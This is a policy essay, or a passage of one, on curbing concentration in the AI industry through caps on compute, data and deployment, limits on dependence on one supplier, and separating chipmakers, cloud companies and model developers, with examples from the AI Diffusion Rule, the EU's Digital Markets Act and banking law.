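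Spending figures suggest that Anthropic is growing faster than OpenAI. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending was tripling each year. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that the two companies will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028 (华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*). He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the last generation. These projections could fail if investment slows. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, and Epoch sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly.

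The law could instead cap each company's share of new purchases, which would not force anyone to sell. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. A limit on purchases would therefore soon change who held most of it. Suppose Google kept its 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of a world stock of 20 million, and could buy 10 percent of new chips. If the stock grew to 60 million, Google could buy 4 million more, and its share would fall to 15 percent. If the stock then grew to 180 million, Google could buy another 12 million, and its share would fall to just under 12 percent.

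Such a cap would have to include chips that companies design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, and about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google. A 10 percent cap on purchases from Nvidia would therefore restrict Microsoft and Meta but not Google, which has more compute than either. Google's share is larger when measured by purchase commitments. Shilov's *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (2026) puts Google's commitments at $811 billion, about 40 percent of the total, although that figure covers memory as well as AI hardware.

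| 10 percent cap on | Companies over the limit at the end of 2025 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Google, Meta and at least one of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Developers that rent their chips |
| Use | OpenAI, if the total covers only operating chips, and perhaps Google | Cloud companies that rent out their chips |
| New purchases | Microsoft and Meta for Nvidia chips, and Google if its TPUs count | Chips a company already has or rents |

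A cap on ownership makes sense if the worry is that cloud companies will overcharge their customers or favour some over others. A cap on use is better for limiting how much AI capability one group commands, because that depends on the chips the group can run. But an owner may be able to take rented chips back when a contract ends, so a law meant to prevent a seizure of power would probably need to cap both ownership and use.

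### Limits on research compute

Some proposals would limit how a developer uses its chips without capping its total computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping the share of compute a developer can use to make AI more capable. Developers would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a developer uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

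This cap might slow AI development, but it would not reduce concentration, because it rises with the size of the company. A developer with 2 million H100-equivalents could use 300,000 of them for capabilities research, and one with 6 million could use 900,000. A developer could also raise its limit by serving more customers, just as banks' securities affiliates could raise their revenue limit by expanding their unrestricted business.

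The definition of capabilities research would matter as much as the percentage. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety work and serving models to customers, partly because outside access to models spreads power. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research. Developers may accept at least a requirement to disclose how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures meant to help the public track AI development.

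### The AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest legal precedent for a compute cap is a US export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It was meant to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries and out of China, rather than to limit the size of companies.

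The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners could get chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes generally could not get them. Most other countries faced several kinds of cap.

Each country in the middle group had an absolute cap on its imports for 2025 to 2027. The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap of 790 million equaled about 50,000 H100s. A company that met strict security standards could get approval to import chips that didn't count toward the national cap. It had its own limit in each country, which rose to about 320,000 H100s over two years.

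Companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured countries could apply for a broader approval. Companies with this approval could put no more than 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 percent outside the favoured group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with 2 million H100-equivalents could place up to 140,000 in a middle-group country such as Brazil and up to 500,000 in total outside the favoured group, and had to keep at least 1 million at home.

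The rule might have made computing power more concentrated in those countries. One approved American cloud company could install 140,000 H100-equivalents in a country where all the buyers without special approval had to share 50,000. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the national total, which helped universities and small firms. But thirty such buyers could together import as much as the national cap allowed.

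The country cap had the same weakness as the 45-megahertz limit on spectrum, because a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as the total grows. Fifty thousand H100s were about 0.75 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2025 but 0.25 percent by the end of the year, and the cap was meant to last until the end of 2027.

The rule never went into full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore shows how a government might write a compute cap, but not how well one would work. It also shows how easily a new administration can drop a cap that Congress has not written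 into law.

### Caps on training a single model

The AI Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a threshold applies to a single model rather than to a company's whole stock of chips.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an absolute cap on computing power in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Governments would ban AI systems whose outputs depend on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, including training, or that run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ a second. Features built into the chips could help enforce the limits, for instance by letting a chip connect only to others on an approved list, or by stopping it after a set amount of computation until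 a regulator renewed permission.

If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, a million of them would perform 4 × 10²⁰ a second and reach Aguirre's limit in about 29 days. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could reach it in about 17 days. At the same speed, the second limit would let one AI system run on about 250,000 H100s at once.

Aguirre's cap would let a company own every AI chip in the world as long as no single model used too many of them, so it is not strictly a structural cap. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A share cap would limit a company's portion of the world's computing power but not how much it could own. A company at a 10 percent cap could hold 2 million H100-equivalents when the world had 20 million, and 6 million when it had 60 million. Six million is more than Google, the largest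 owner, had at the end of 2025. A share cap would therefore do little by itself to prevent a seizure of power.

### How fast a fixed cap would loosen

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, such as better algorithms and better-filtered data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by this reduction in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that takes 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁶ a year from now.

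The table applies this rate to a cap of 10²⁷ operations.

| Years after the cap begins | Operations needed at the start to match a model at the cap | Cap needed to keep capability the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

With a sixfold annual gain, the cap would be ten times looser after about 15 months. Regulators often take much longer than that to act. The Federal Reserve took more than four years to put the limit on bank liabilities into effect, and over four years the same gain would make the cap about 1,300 times looser.

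Congress could write a yearly reduction into the law, but then the regulator would have to watch many more companies. After three years the cap would be 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about four and a half months. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may require lower limits, or may eventually make the amount of compute largely irrelevant. In that case, he writes, governments would have to regulate models by their risks or capabilities.

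The sixfold rate is uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the rate is much higher for developers catching up with models others have already built. A commenter objected that the estimate relies on models such as Llama and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily do better. If the objection is right, 60 is too high for progress at the frontier. But a cap meant to keep a known dangerous capability from spreading has to allow for the catch-up rate, which may well be more than sixfold.

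A strict cap might also slow the gains themselves. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer that could not do the larger run would miss most of the benefit. A cap well below the size of current training runs could therefore loosen more slowly than the table suggests.

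An absolute cap on a company's total chips would also loosen in this way, even as it tightened relative to the industry, because better algorithms would let the company do more with the same chips every year.

### Does compute still track capability?

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the size of a training run has become a poor guide to a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed how well the company's models, including three unreleased ones, predict text. He wrote that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier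 without ever exceeding that amount in one run.

Aguirre's proposed cap on training is ten times higher, so it would not have stopped most of these models. California's and New York's AI safety laws (SB 53 and the RAISE Act) use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for safety obligations, so they would also miss models trained with less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic's disclosure is more credible because it supports a rule that would burden the company.

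The disclosure covers most but not all of the company's 2026 models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large amounts of compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the most capable Claude models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations and guessed that Anthropic's next large model would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If that guess is right, Aguirre's cap would still stop the largest new training runs, at least for now.

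OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's general capability index (149 against 137). A limit set between the two losses would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, whereas making a finished model less capable would lose them customers.

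Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. A cap should therefore apply to a company's total compute rather than its largest training run. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the 1.19 million that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. A limit of that size on a single run would not restrict how the company used its chips for the rest of the year.

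If better algorithms were available to every developer, a share cap would still limit each company's computing power relative to its competitors', because all of them could do more with their 10 percent. But developers keep many of their methods secret. If one developer needed only a third as much compute as its competitors for the same result, it could do as much with 10 percent of the world's chips as a competitor could with 30 percent.

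## Could data or the deployment of models be capped?

A law could also try to limit a developer's data or the deployment of its models, but data is much harder to ration than chips, and there is no single obvious way to measure deployment.

### Why data is hard to ration

Any number of companies can use the same data at once, whereas a chip can do only one company's work at a time. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in early 2024 and to OpenAI a few months later, and the second deal did not reduce Google's access to them.

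A company's share of data is hard to define because several companies can hold the same data. Suppose three developers each have a copy of the same 10 trillion words of web text. Each has a third of the copies but all of the text. Under a 40 percent cap, all three would comply if the regulator counted copies, and all three would be over the limit if it counted how much of the text each one had.

Divestiture would not work well either. A company can sell a dataset and keep a copy. Even if it deletes the copy, it still has the models trained on it. Regulators can order a company to delete those too, as the FTC did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had built facial recognition models from users' photos without proper consent. But destroying a leading AI model would be a drastic way to enforce a cap on data, and it would not help competitors get any.

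The quantity of data is also a poor guide to its value. A few thousand hard problems with expert-checked solutions may improve a model more than millions of repetitive web pages. A company that reached a cap on data volume would discard its worst data first, so a loose cap would barely affect it.

Models can also produce training data. A developer can have a model attempt a programming problem many times, then train it on the attempts that pass an automatic test. A cap on data from outside would encourage companies to rely more on this method, which favours those with the most chips. Capping generated data as well would in effect be another cap on computing power, but harder to check.

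Companies that control data can still keep competitors out. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, counts access to data among four chokepoints that established companies can use against newer ones. Lawmakers have mostly responded with rules on how companies combine, share and license data, without limiting how much they hold.

### The EU's limit on combining personal data

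The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes conduct rules on "gatekeepers", which are very large companies whose platforms other businesses rely on to reach customers. One rule bars a gatekeeper from combining people's personal data across its services without their consent. This works like a separation rule for data inside one company, except each user can waive it.

Meta's case shows how slowly such a rule can take effect. When the obligations became binding in March 2024, Meta offered Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between paying for an ad-free version and consenting to the use of their data. In April 2025 the European Commission found that this choice did not let users consent freely to Meta combining their data (European Audiovisual Observatory (2025)). It fined Meta €200 million, about half a day of the company's 2024 revenue.

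The fine did not bring Meta into compliance, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). Meta had already introduced a free option in November 2024 that was supposed to use less data. The consumer group BEUC (2026) complained that this option appeared late in the sequence of screens and was unclearly worded. BEUC described Meta's next changes, made under threat of recurring fines, as minor. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that from January 2026, 22 months after the rule began to apply, Meta would offer users a real choice between seeing fully personalised ads and sharing less data.

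Even perfect compliance might not limit a company's data much. If 90 percent of users agree to share everything, the company can still combine all of those users' data. A stricter rule would ban some combinations even when users consent, but it would also rule out features that people may want, such as an assistant that can read both their email and their calendar.

### Google's duty to share search data

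Another DMA rule requires Google to give competing search engines anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google has had more than 90 percent of the European search market for decades, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. It uses the data from those searches to improve its results, which makes it harder for competitors to catch up.

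Google's first offer gave competitors little they could use. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that Google released the data once a quarter and that they were 4.5 months old on average. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This protected privacy but excluded rare searches, where small search engines need the most help because they already see plenty of common ones. The Commission found that Google had removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and that hardly any competitors had taken up the offer.

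In July 2026 the Commission told Google in detail how to comply. Google must remove account details and exact times, and leave out searches that contain rare terms such as full names or card numbers. It must also ensure that at least 1,000 people share each user's combination of location, device type and language. Competitors can receive the data for up to five years, with a delay of at least seven days, at a price based on Google's cost of sharing it. They must pass an independent audit before receiving any data and at least once a year afterwards.

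AI chatbots that search the web can qualify to receive the data, but their developers are not allowed to use it to train general-purpose models. The order could therefore help a chatbot find better web pages without doing much to help its developer build a more capable model. It could also help companies that are already powerful, such as OpenAI, which may be among the recipients. The Commission lets Google charge very large recipients more but does not exclude them.

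Google objects mainly on privacy grounds. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that people's searches would be "exposed to unfamiliar companies, without adequate anonymization of the data" (AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026)). After AOL released supposedly anonymous search logs in 2006, journalists identified some users by reading their searches in sequence. The Commission's order reduces that risk by letting Google link no more than three searches by the same person. But a search made up entirely of common words can still be unique, as Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out.

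The same legal commentary points out that the price gives Google a reason to delay sharing or to make the data less useful. The price covers only costs and a modest return, so Google earns almost nothing from sharing and loses customers if its competitors improve. Google also has to vet applicants, including for links to risky foreign governments, which the commentary argues is a job for public authorities. A search engine less than two years old must have raised more than €50 million to qualify, so the order may shut out some of the newcomers it could have helped.

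Google challenged the order in the EU's General Court on September 29, 2026 (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)). It also asked the court to suspend the data-sharing requirement in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court does so, sharing must start in January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026)), nearly three years after the duty took effect. Google will still keep all of its own data, so while a duty to share can help competitors catch up, it doesn't limit what the largest company can do.

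The Commission has also fined companies under other parts of the DMA. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting how app developers direct customers to cheaper offers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). An April 2026 review of the DMA found the law "fit for purpose" (Pinsent Masons). Many of those consulted wanted it to cover AI and cloud computing more fully, but the Commission decided to focus on enforcing the existing rules (Tech Policy Press).

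### Exclusive data licences

A law can also stop a company from buying exclusive access to data. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 generally barred public bodies from granting exclusive rights to reuse certain protected data, such as health records. It allowed exceptions of up to 12 months for services in the public interest that would not otherwise be possible.

A similar ban could cover exclusive licenses for private data. Suppose a hospital group could license its medical scans to four developers for $30 million each, or $120 million in total. The largest developer might offer $150 million for exclusive rights if keeping the scans from its competitors were valuable enough to it. A ban would rule out that offer, so all four developers would get the scans.

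The hospital group would lose $30 million, though, and might collect fewer scans in future. Allowing short periods of exclusivity would preserve some of its incentive to collect them. A ban also wouldn't cover data that a company collects from its own users, which may be the hardest for competitors to replace.

### Measuring deployment

A cap on deployment would limit how widely people use one company's models. The simplest measure is the number of users. The EU's Digital Markets Act already uses this measure to help identify gatekeepers, with a general threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a count of users treats someone who asks for one recipe a month the same as an engineer who runs AI agents all day. The national television cap's count of households had a similar flaw.

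Revenue gives more weight to heavy use but misses free products, and a company can reduce its share by cutting prices. A regulator could instead count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Token counts are closer to the amount of work the models do, but one model may need ten times as many tokens as another for the same task, so the more efficient model could do ten times as much work under the same cap.

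A regulator could also measure a company's share of one critical sector, such as hospitals. In this invented example, three companies face a cap of 30 percent.

| Company | Main business | Users | Revenue | Tokens | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free chatbot | 45% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| B | Agents for businesses | 15% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| C | Medical software | 5% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
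| All others | | 35% | 20% | 35% | 10% |

Company A exceeds the limit only on users, Company B on revenue and tokens, and Company C only on hospitals. Vipra and Korinek found the 2023 market concentrated whether they measured it by visits to chatbots or by the value of the companies. A regulator could not count on different measures agreeing, and would have to choose one that fits the danger. Revenue is a reasonable guide to market power, and the number of users is a reasonable guide to a company's influence over public opinion. If the danger is dependence on a single point of failure, the company's share of each critical sector matters most.

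To comply with a 30 percent cap, Company A would have to lose a third of its users if they all moved to competitors, or nearly half if they stopped using AI. It could do this by closing its service to new customers or by charging for it, in which case a cap meant to protect users from a dominant company could make them pay more.

European regulators have so far tried to open up distribution instead of limiting it. From July 2027, Android users in the EU will be able to start a competing AI assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in their apps, as they can with Google's. The European Commission has separately ordered Meta to restore competing assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp for up to three years while the Commission investigates (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). These measures make switching easier, but one assistant can still take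 nearly the whole market if nearly everyone prefers it.

### The bank lending limit

Banking law takes another approach by limiting how much one institution depends on another. A US national bank may generally lend no more than 15 percent of its capital to one borrower. It may lend another 10 percent if easily sold collateral, such as listed shares, fully covers the extra amount.

A bank with $1 billion of capital can therefore lend one company $150 million, or $250 million if the last $100 million is secured in this way. If the company fails and repays nothing on a $150 million loan, the bank loses 15 percent of its capital but survives. The rule doesn't limit the size of the borrower, which could borrow $150 million from each of ten such banks.

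Omarova and Steele include lending limits among the banking rules that work like antitrust law. An AI rule would need an equivalent of the requirement that banks combine loans to separate borrowers in some cases when applying the limit, for instance when the same source of income will repay them all. Without that requirement, a company could get round the lending limit by borrowing through several subsidiaries.

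### A limit on dependence

A similar rule for AI could bar a hospital system, ministry or bank from relying on one model supplier for more than a set share of its important work. The rule would apply only to the customer, so the supplier could still grow to any size by serving more customers.

The limit would have to apply to each kind of work separately. Suppose a hospital system uses one supplier to read all its scans and another to check all its prescriptions. Each supplier does half of the work overall, but if either fails, an essential service stops. The regulator would also have to check which model each product runs on, as banks check whether borrowers are related, because products from different companies may run on the same model.

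Limiting how much each customer depends on one supplier would have different effects from capping the supplier's share of the sector. Suppose a supplier's models do half of the AI work in a country's 100 hospitals. If they do all of the work in 50 hospitals, the supplier complies with a 50 percent cap on its share of the sector, but an outage leaves those 50 with no AI. If they do half of the work in every hospital, as a 50 percent limit on dependence would require, an outage affects all 100 but leaves each with another supplier. That is usually safer, provided that the other supplier can take on the extra work. If it has no spare capacity, half of the work will still have to wait.

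Having two suppliers also helps less if their models fail in the same way. Corrigan warns that American AI could become a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical products with similar weaknesses. Two models trained by similar methods on much of the same data might miss the same rare tumour or be vulnerable to the same attack. A regulator could test for this by giving both models the same difficult cases and counting how often they make the same mistake.

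### Rules on critical suppliers to finance

Financial regulators in the UK and the EU already worry about many banks relying on the same few technology companies. They have mainly tried to make these suppliers more reliable, and neither the UK nor the EU has set a maximum share for any supplier.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required a bank to consider whether it could easily replace a supplier before signing a contract for an important service. The bank must also have a plan for leaving the supplier. European regulators also designate the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

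Regulators can inspect a designated supplier. If it refuses to provide information, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover each day, for up to six months. They can also recommend changes, which the supplier may decline to make if it explains why. A national regulator can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of the service.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then set standards for the supplier, give it directions and require it to test how it would cope with severe disruption. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, it must also report serious incidents.

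Under these laws, a regulator acting for all banks can inspect a huge cloud company and make it fix a weakness. A single bank has little power to do either, and a dependence limit would not change that. But a well-supervised supplier can still fail, or cut off a customer for commercial or political reasons. The two approaches would work well together, and governments could extend both to hospitals and ministries. A ministry with a second supplier would also find it easier to refuse a developer's demands.

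### Customers' choices and use inside the company

The strongest argument against a deployment cap is that it turns people away from the product they prefer. This can do serious harm when a model does important work. Suppose a hospital system has 100,000 scans to read each month. The best model makes a serious mistake on one scan in 1,000, and the second best on three in 1,000. A cap that made the hospital move 40,000 scans to the second model would lead to 80 more serious mistakes every month, which might be more harm than an outage would ever do.

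A supporter of limits could reply that customers have little reason to consider the risk their choices pose to everyone else. A hospital may prefer the most popular model even though the country would be safer if hospitals used several. The government could also apply the rule only to institutions that provide essential services, leaving individuals free to choose any chatbot. To avoid the extra mistakes, it could let a hospital use the best model for everything if the hospital kept another ready and regularly showed that it could switch. This wouldn't reduce the leading supplier's share, but it would deal with the main danger to patients.

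A harder objection to answer is that a deployment cap does not cover a developer's internal use of its models. A company could comply with any limit on users or revenue while running its most capable model only for its own research. Anthropic's recent disclosure about its models' performance included three that it had not released.

A deployment cap could even speed up capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and 64 percent for capabilities research. If a cap halved the compute used to serve customers and the developer moved the spare chips to capabilities research, that research would rise to 73.5 percent of its compute.

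A cap on deployment could slow a developer's research over several years, because sales help pay for chips. A developer that loses half its sales will find it harder to buy the next generation of hardware. But investors may cover the loss if they expect a large enough reward later, and a government that wanted the technology for itself could do the same.

A cap on tokens could instead count the developer's own use as well as its customers'. That would cover internal research, but it would work much like a cap on the use of computing power, and the regulator would need reliable records of what the developer's chips were doing.

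## Should chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers be kept apart?

A separation rule would limit which businesses an AI company can combine, however large each one grows, whereas a cap would limit the company's computing power or number of users. Glass-Steagall separated businesses this way in banking, and the 1982 settlement did so at AT&T. The usual argument for such a rule in AI is that a company selling something every developer needs, such as chips or cloud computing, shouldn't also compete with the developers that buy it.

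### The layers and the ties between them

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In 2024, for example, the ChatGPT application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. The model layer also includes the ways developers get access to models. They can pay to connect to the owner's servers, or download a model from a model hub, a site that hosts models.

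Google works in all four layers. It designs its TPU chips, rents them out through its cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine and phones. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, run the two largest clouds and train their own models. Investments and supply contracts tie these companies to the developers that have no cloud business. The sums below come from company announcements, except Google's stake, which comes from court filings.

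| Investor | Developer | Investment | What the developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% (October 2025) | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion (February 2026) | Cloud services, partly on Amazon's chips |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion (February 2026) | Chips, mostly through cloud companies |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion (by the end of 2024) | Cloud services, partly on Amazon's chips |
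| Google | Anthropic | About 14% (early 2025) | Cloud services and TPUs |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion (November 2025) | $30 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion (November 2025) | Chips, mostly through cloud companies |

Suppliers can afford to pay more for stakes in model developers than other investors can. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud. If those services cost $5 billion to provide, the cloud company earns $3 billion back, and the stake costs it a net $7 billion. A pension fund would pay the full $10 billion. A January 2025 FTC staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money with their investors. The investors also gained some rights to be consulted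 and could see sensitive technical and business information.

Britain's competition authority examined the same three partnerships and concluded that it could not review any of them as a merger. It thought Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. So a separation rule that covered only controlling stakes would not apply to any of the three partnerships.

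### Who would have to sell what

Narechania and Sitaraman want to separate the cloud from the layers above it. A cloud company would sell computing power to any customer, as a utility sells electricity, and would have no models or applications of its own to favour. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would each have to sell either their cloud business or everything they build on it. For Microsoft, that could mean choosing between its cloud and Office. The companies could probably keep their chip businesses, because Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators might want chips and clouds to stay together.

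The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several separations that policymakers could require. The institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, offers them as examples rather than as a single plan, and does not name the companies each would affect. The table applies them to today's industry.

| Separation on AI Now's list | Companies affected | What they would give up |
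|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies may not sell foundation models | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Their models or their cloud |
| Big technology companies may not own a cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Their cloud |
| Model developers may not enter other AI markets | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Perhaps their chip projects, data centres or coding tools |
| Chip designers may not invest in developers | Nvidia, and also Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic |

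AI Now's first proposed separation is milder than Narechania and Sitaraman's because it would let Microsoft keep both Office and its cloud. The third is the vaguest. It would force OpenAI to sell ChatGPT, its main product, if ChatGPT counts as a separate market from the model behind it. The fourth is broader than it seems, because the three largest cloud companies all design chips. AI Now also suggests barring big technology companies from owning energy companies and data centres, which would be by far the most drastic change on its list.

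Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the best models to stay concentrated whatever the law does. They are more concerned about the boundary between models and the businesses that use them, and they ask regulators to watch developers' ties with suppliers and customers. A separation rule based on this reasoning would let OpenAI sell its models to law firms and hospitals but not buy a legal or medical software company. It would also make OpenAI sell any such business it already owned. Because a separated developer could still overcharge, Vipra and Korinek would regulate leading developers somewhat like utilities, requiring them to charge reasonable prices and give customers equal access.

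Any of these rules could leave the largest companies large. If Google had sold its cloud business at the end of 2025 and kept only the half of its AI compute that it used itself, it would still have had more compute than OpenAI used. Barring developers from owning data centres would cut Google's holdings much further, but it would also stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming less dependent on the cloud companies.

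### Is separation easier to enforce?

The main alternative to separation is a conduct rule that lets a cloud company keep its models but makes it treat competing developers equally. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this second best because it is harder to enforce. A regulator would have to find out whether Google had given its own researchers new chips sooner, or charged Anthropic more for the same service. The developers best placed to complain might keep quiet for fear of annoying a supplier they need. Under a separation rule, the regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business.

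The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. Congress worried that railways that owned coal mines would give their own coal the best rates. But in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that owning shares in a coal company did not by itself give a railway an interest in that company's coal. Railways could then keep their mines in subsidiaries, and the government spent years in court trying to show that particular subsidiaries were not really independent. Although the forbidden business was easy to recognise, it was hard to define what counted as an "interest" in it, and minority stakes in AI developers would raise the same difficulty.

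Separation also leaves some conduct to regulate. A cloud company with no models of its own could still refuse a developer it disliked or give a larger one a secret discount. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore add equal-access rules and published prices to separation. They would also consider a publicly owned cloud, partly so that researchers could afford computing power. Separation would still make the regulator's job easier by removing the cloud company's incentive to weaken developers that compete with its own models.

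### The costs of separation

Companies that design chips, data centres and models together can fit each part to the others and avoid adding a profit margin at every stage. Suppose 100 customers would use a cloud service if it were free, and one leaves for each dollar added to the hourly price. The chips cost $20 an hour per customer, and the cloud company has no other costs. A monopoly that owned both the chips and the cloud would earn the most by charging $60 an hour, which 40 customers would pay.

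Now suppose the chipmaker and the cloud company are separate monopolies. The chipmaker does best by charging the cloud company $60, and the cloud company then does best by charging its customers $80. Only 20 customers buy, and the two companies' combined profit falls from $1,600 an hour to $1,200, so separation leaves both customers and companies worse off. But if several cloud companies competed, they would push the price back towards the $60 they paid for chips, and customers would lose nothing. This harm from separation therefore depends on how much competition remains in each layer.

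Evidence from other industries partly supports critics of separation. In a 2007 review, *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, the economists Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade found that owning successive stages of a business usually made firms more efficient and benefited consumers. They concluded that authorities should have to prove harm before intervening. Marissa Beck and Fiona Scott Morton reviewed the evidence again in 2021 and found it too mixed to presume that vertical mergers are beneficial. Neither review could cover an industry that has grown as fast as AI.

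Companies can also design products together without having the same owner. Anthropic trains models on chips from both Google and Amazon, and Google works with the chip company Broadcom on its TPUs. Contracts like these are harder to write when each side has to reveal its secrets, so separation would probably lose some, but not all, of the benefit of joint design.

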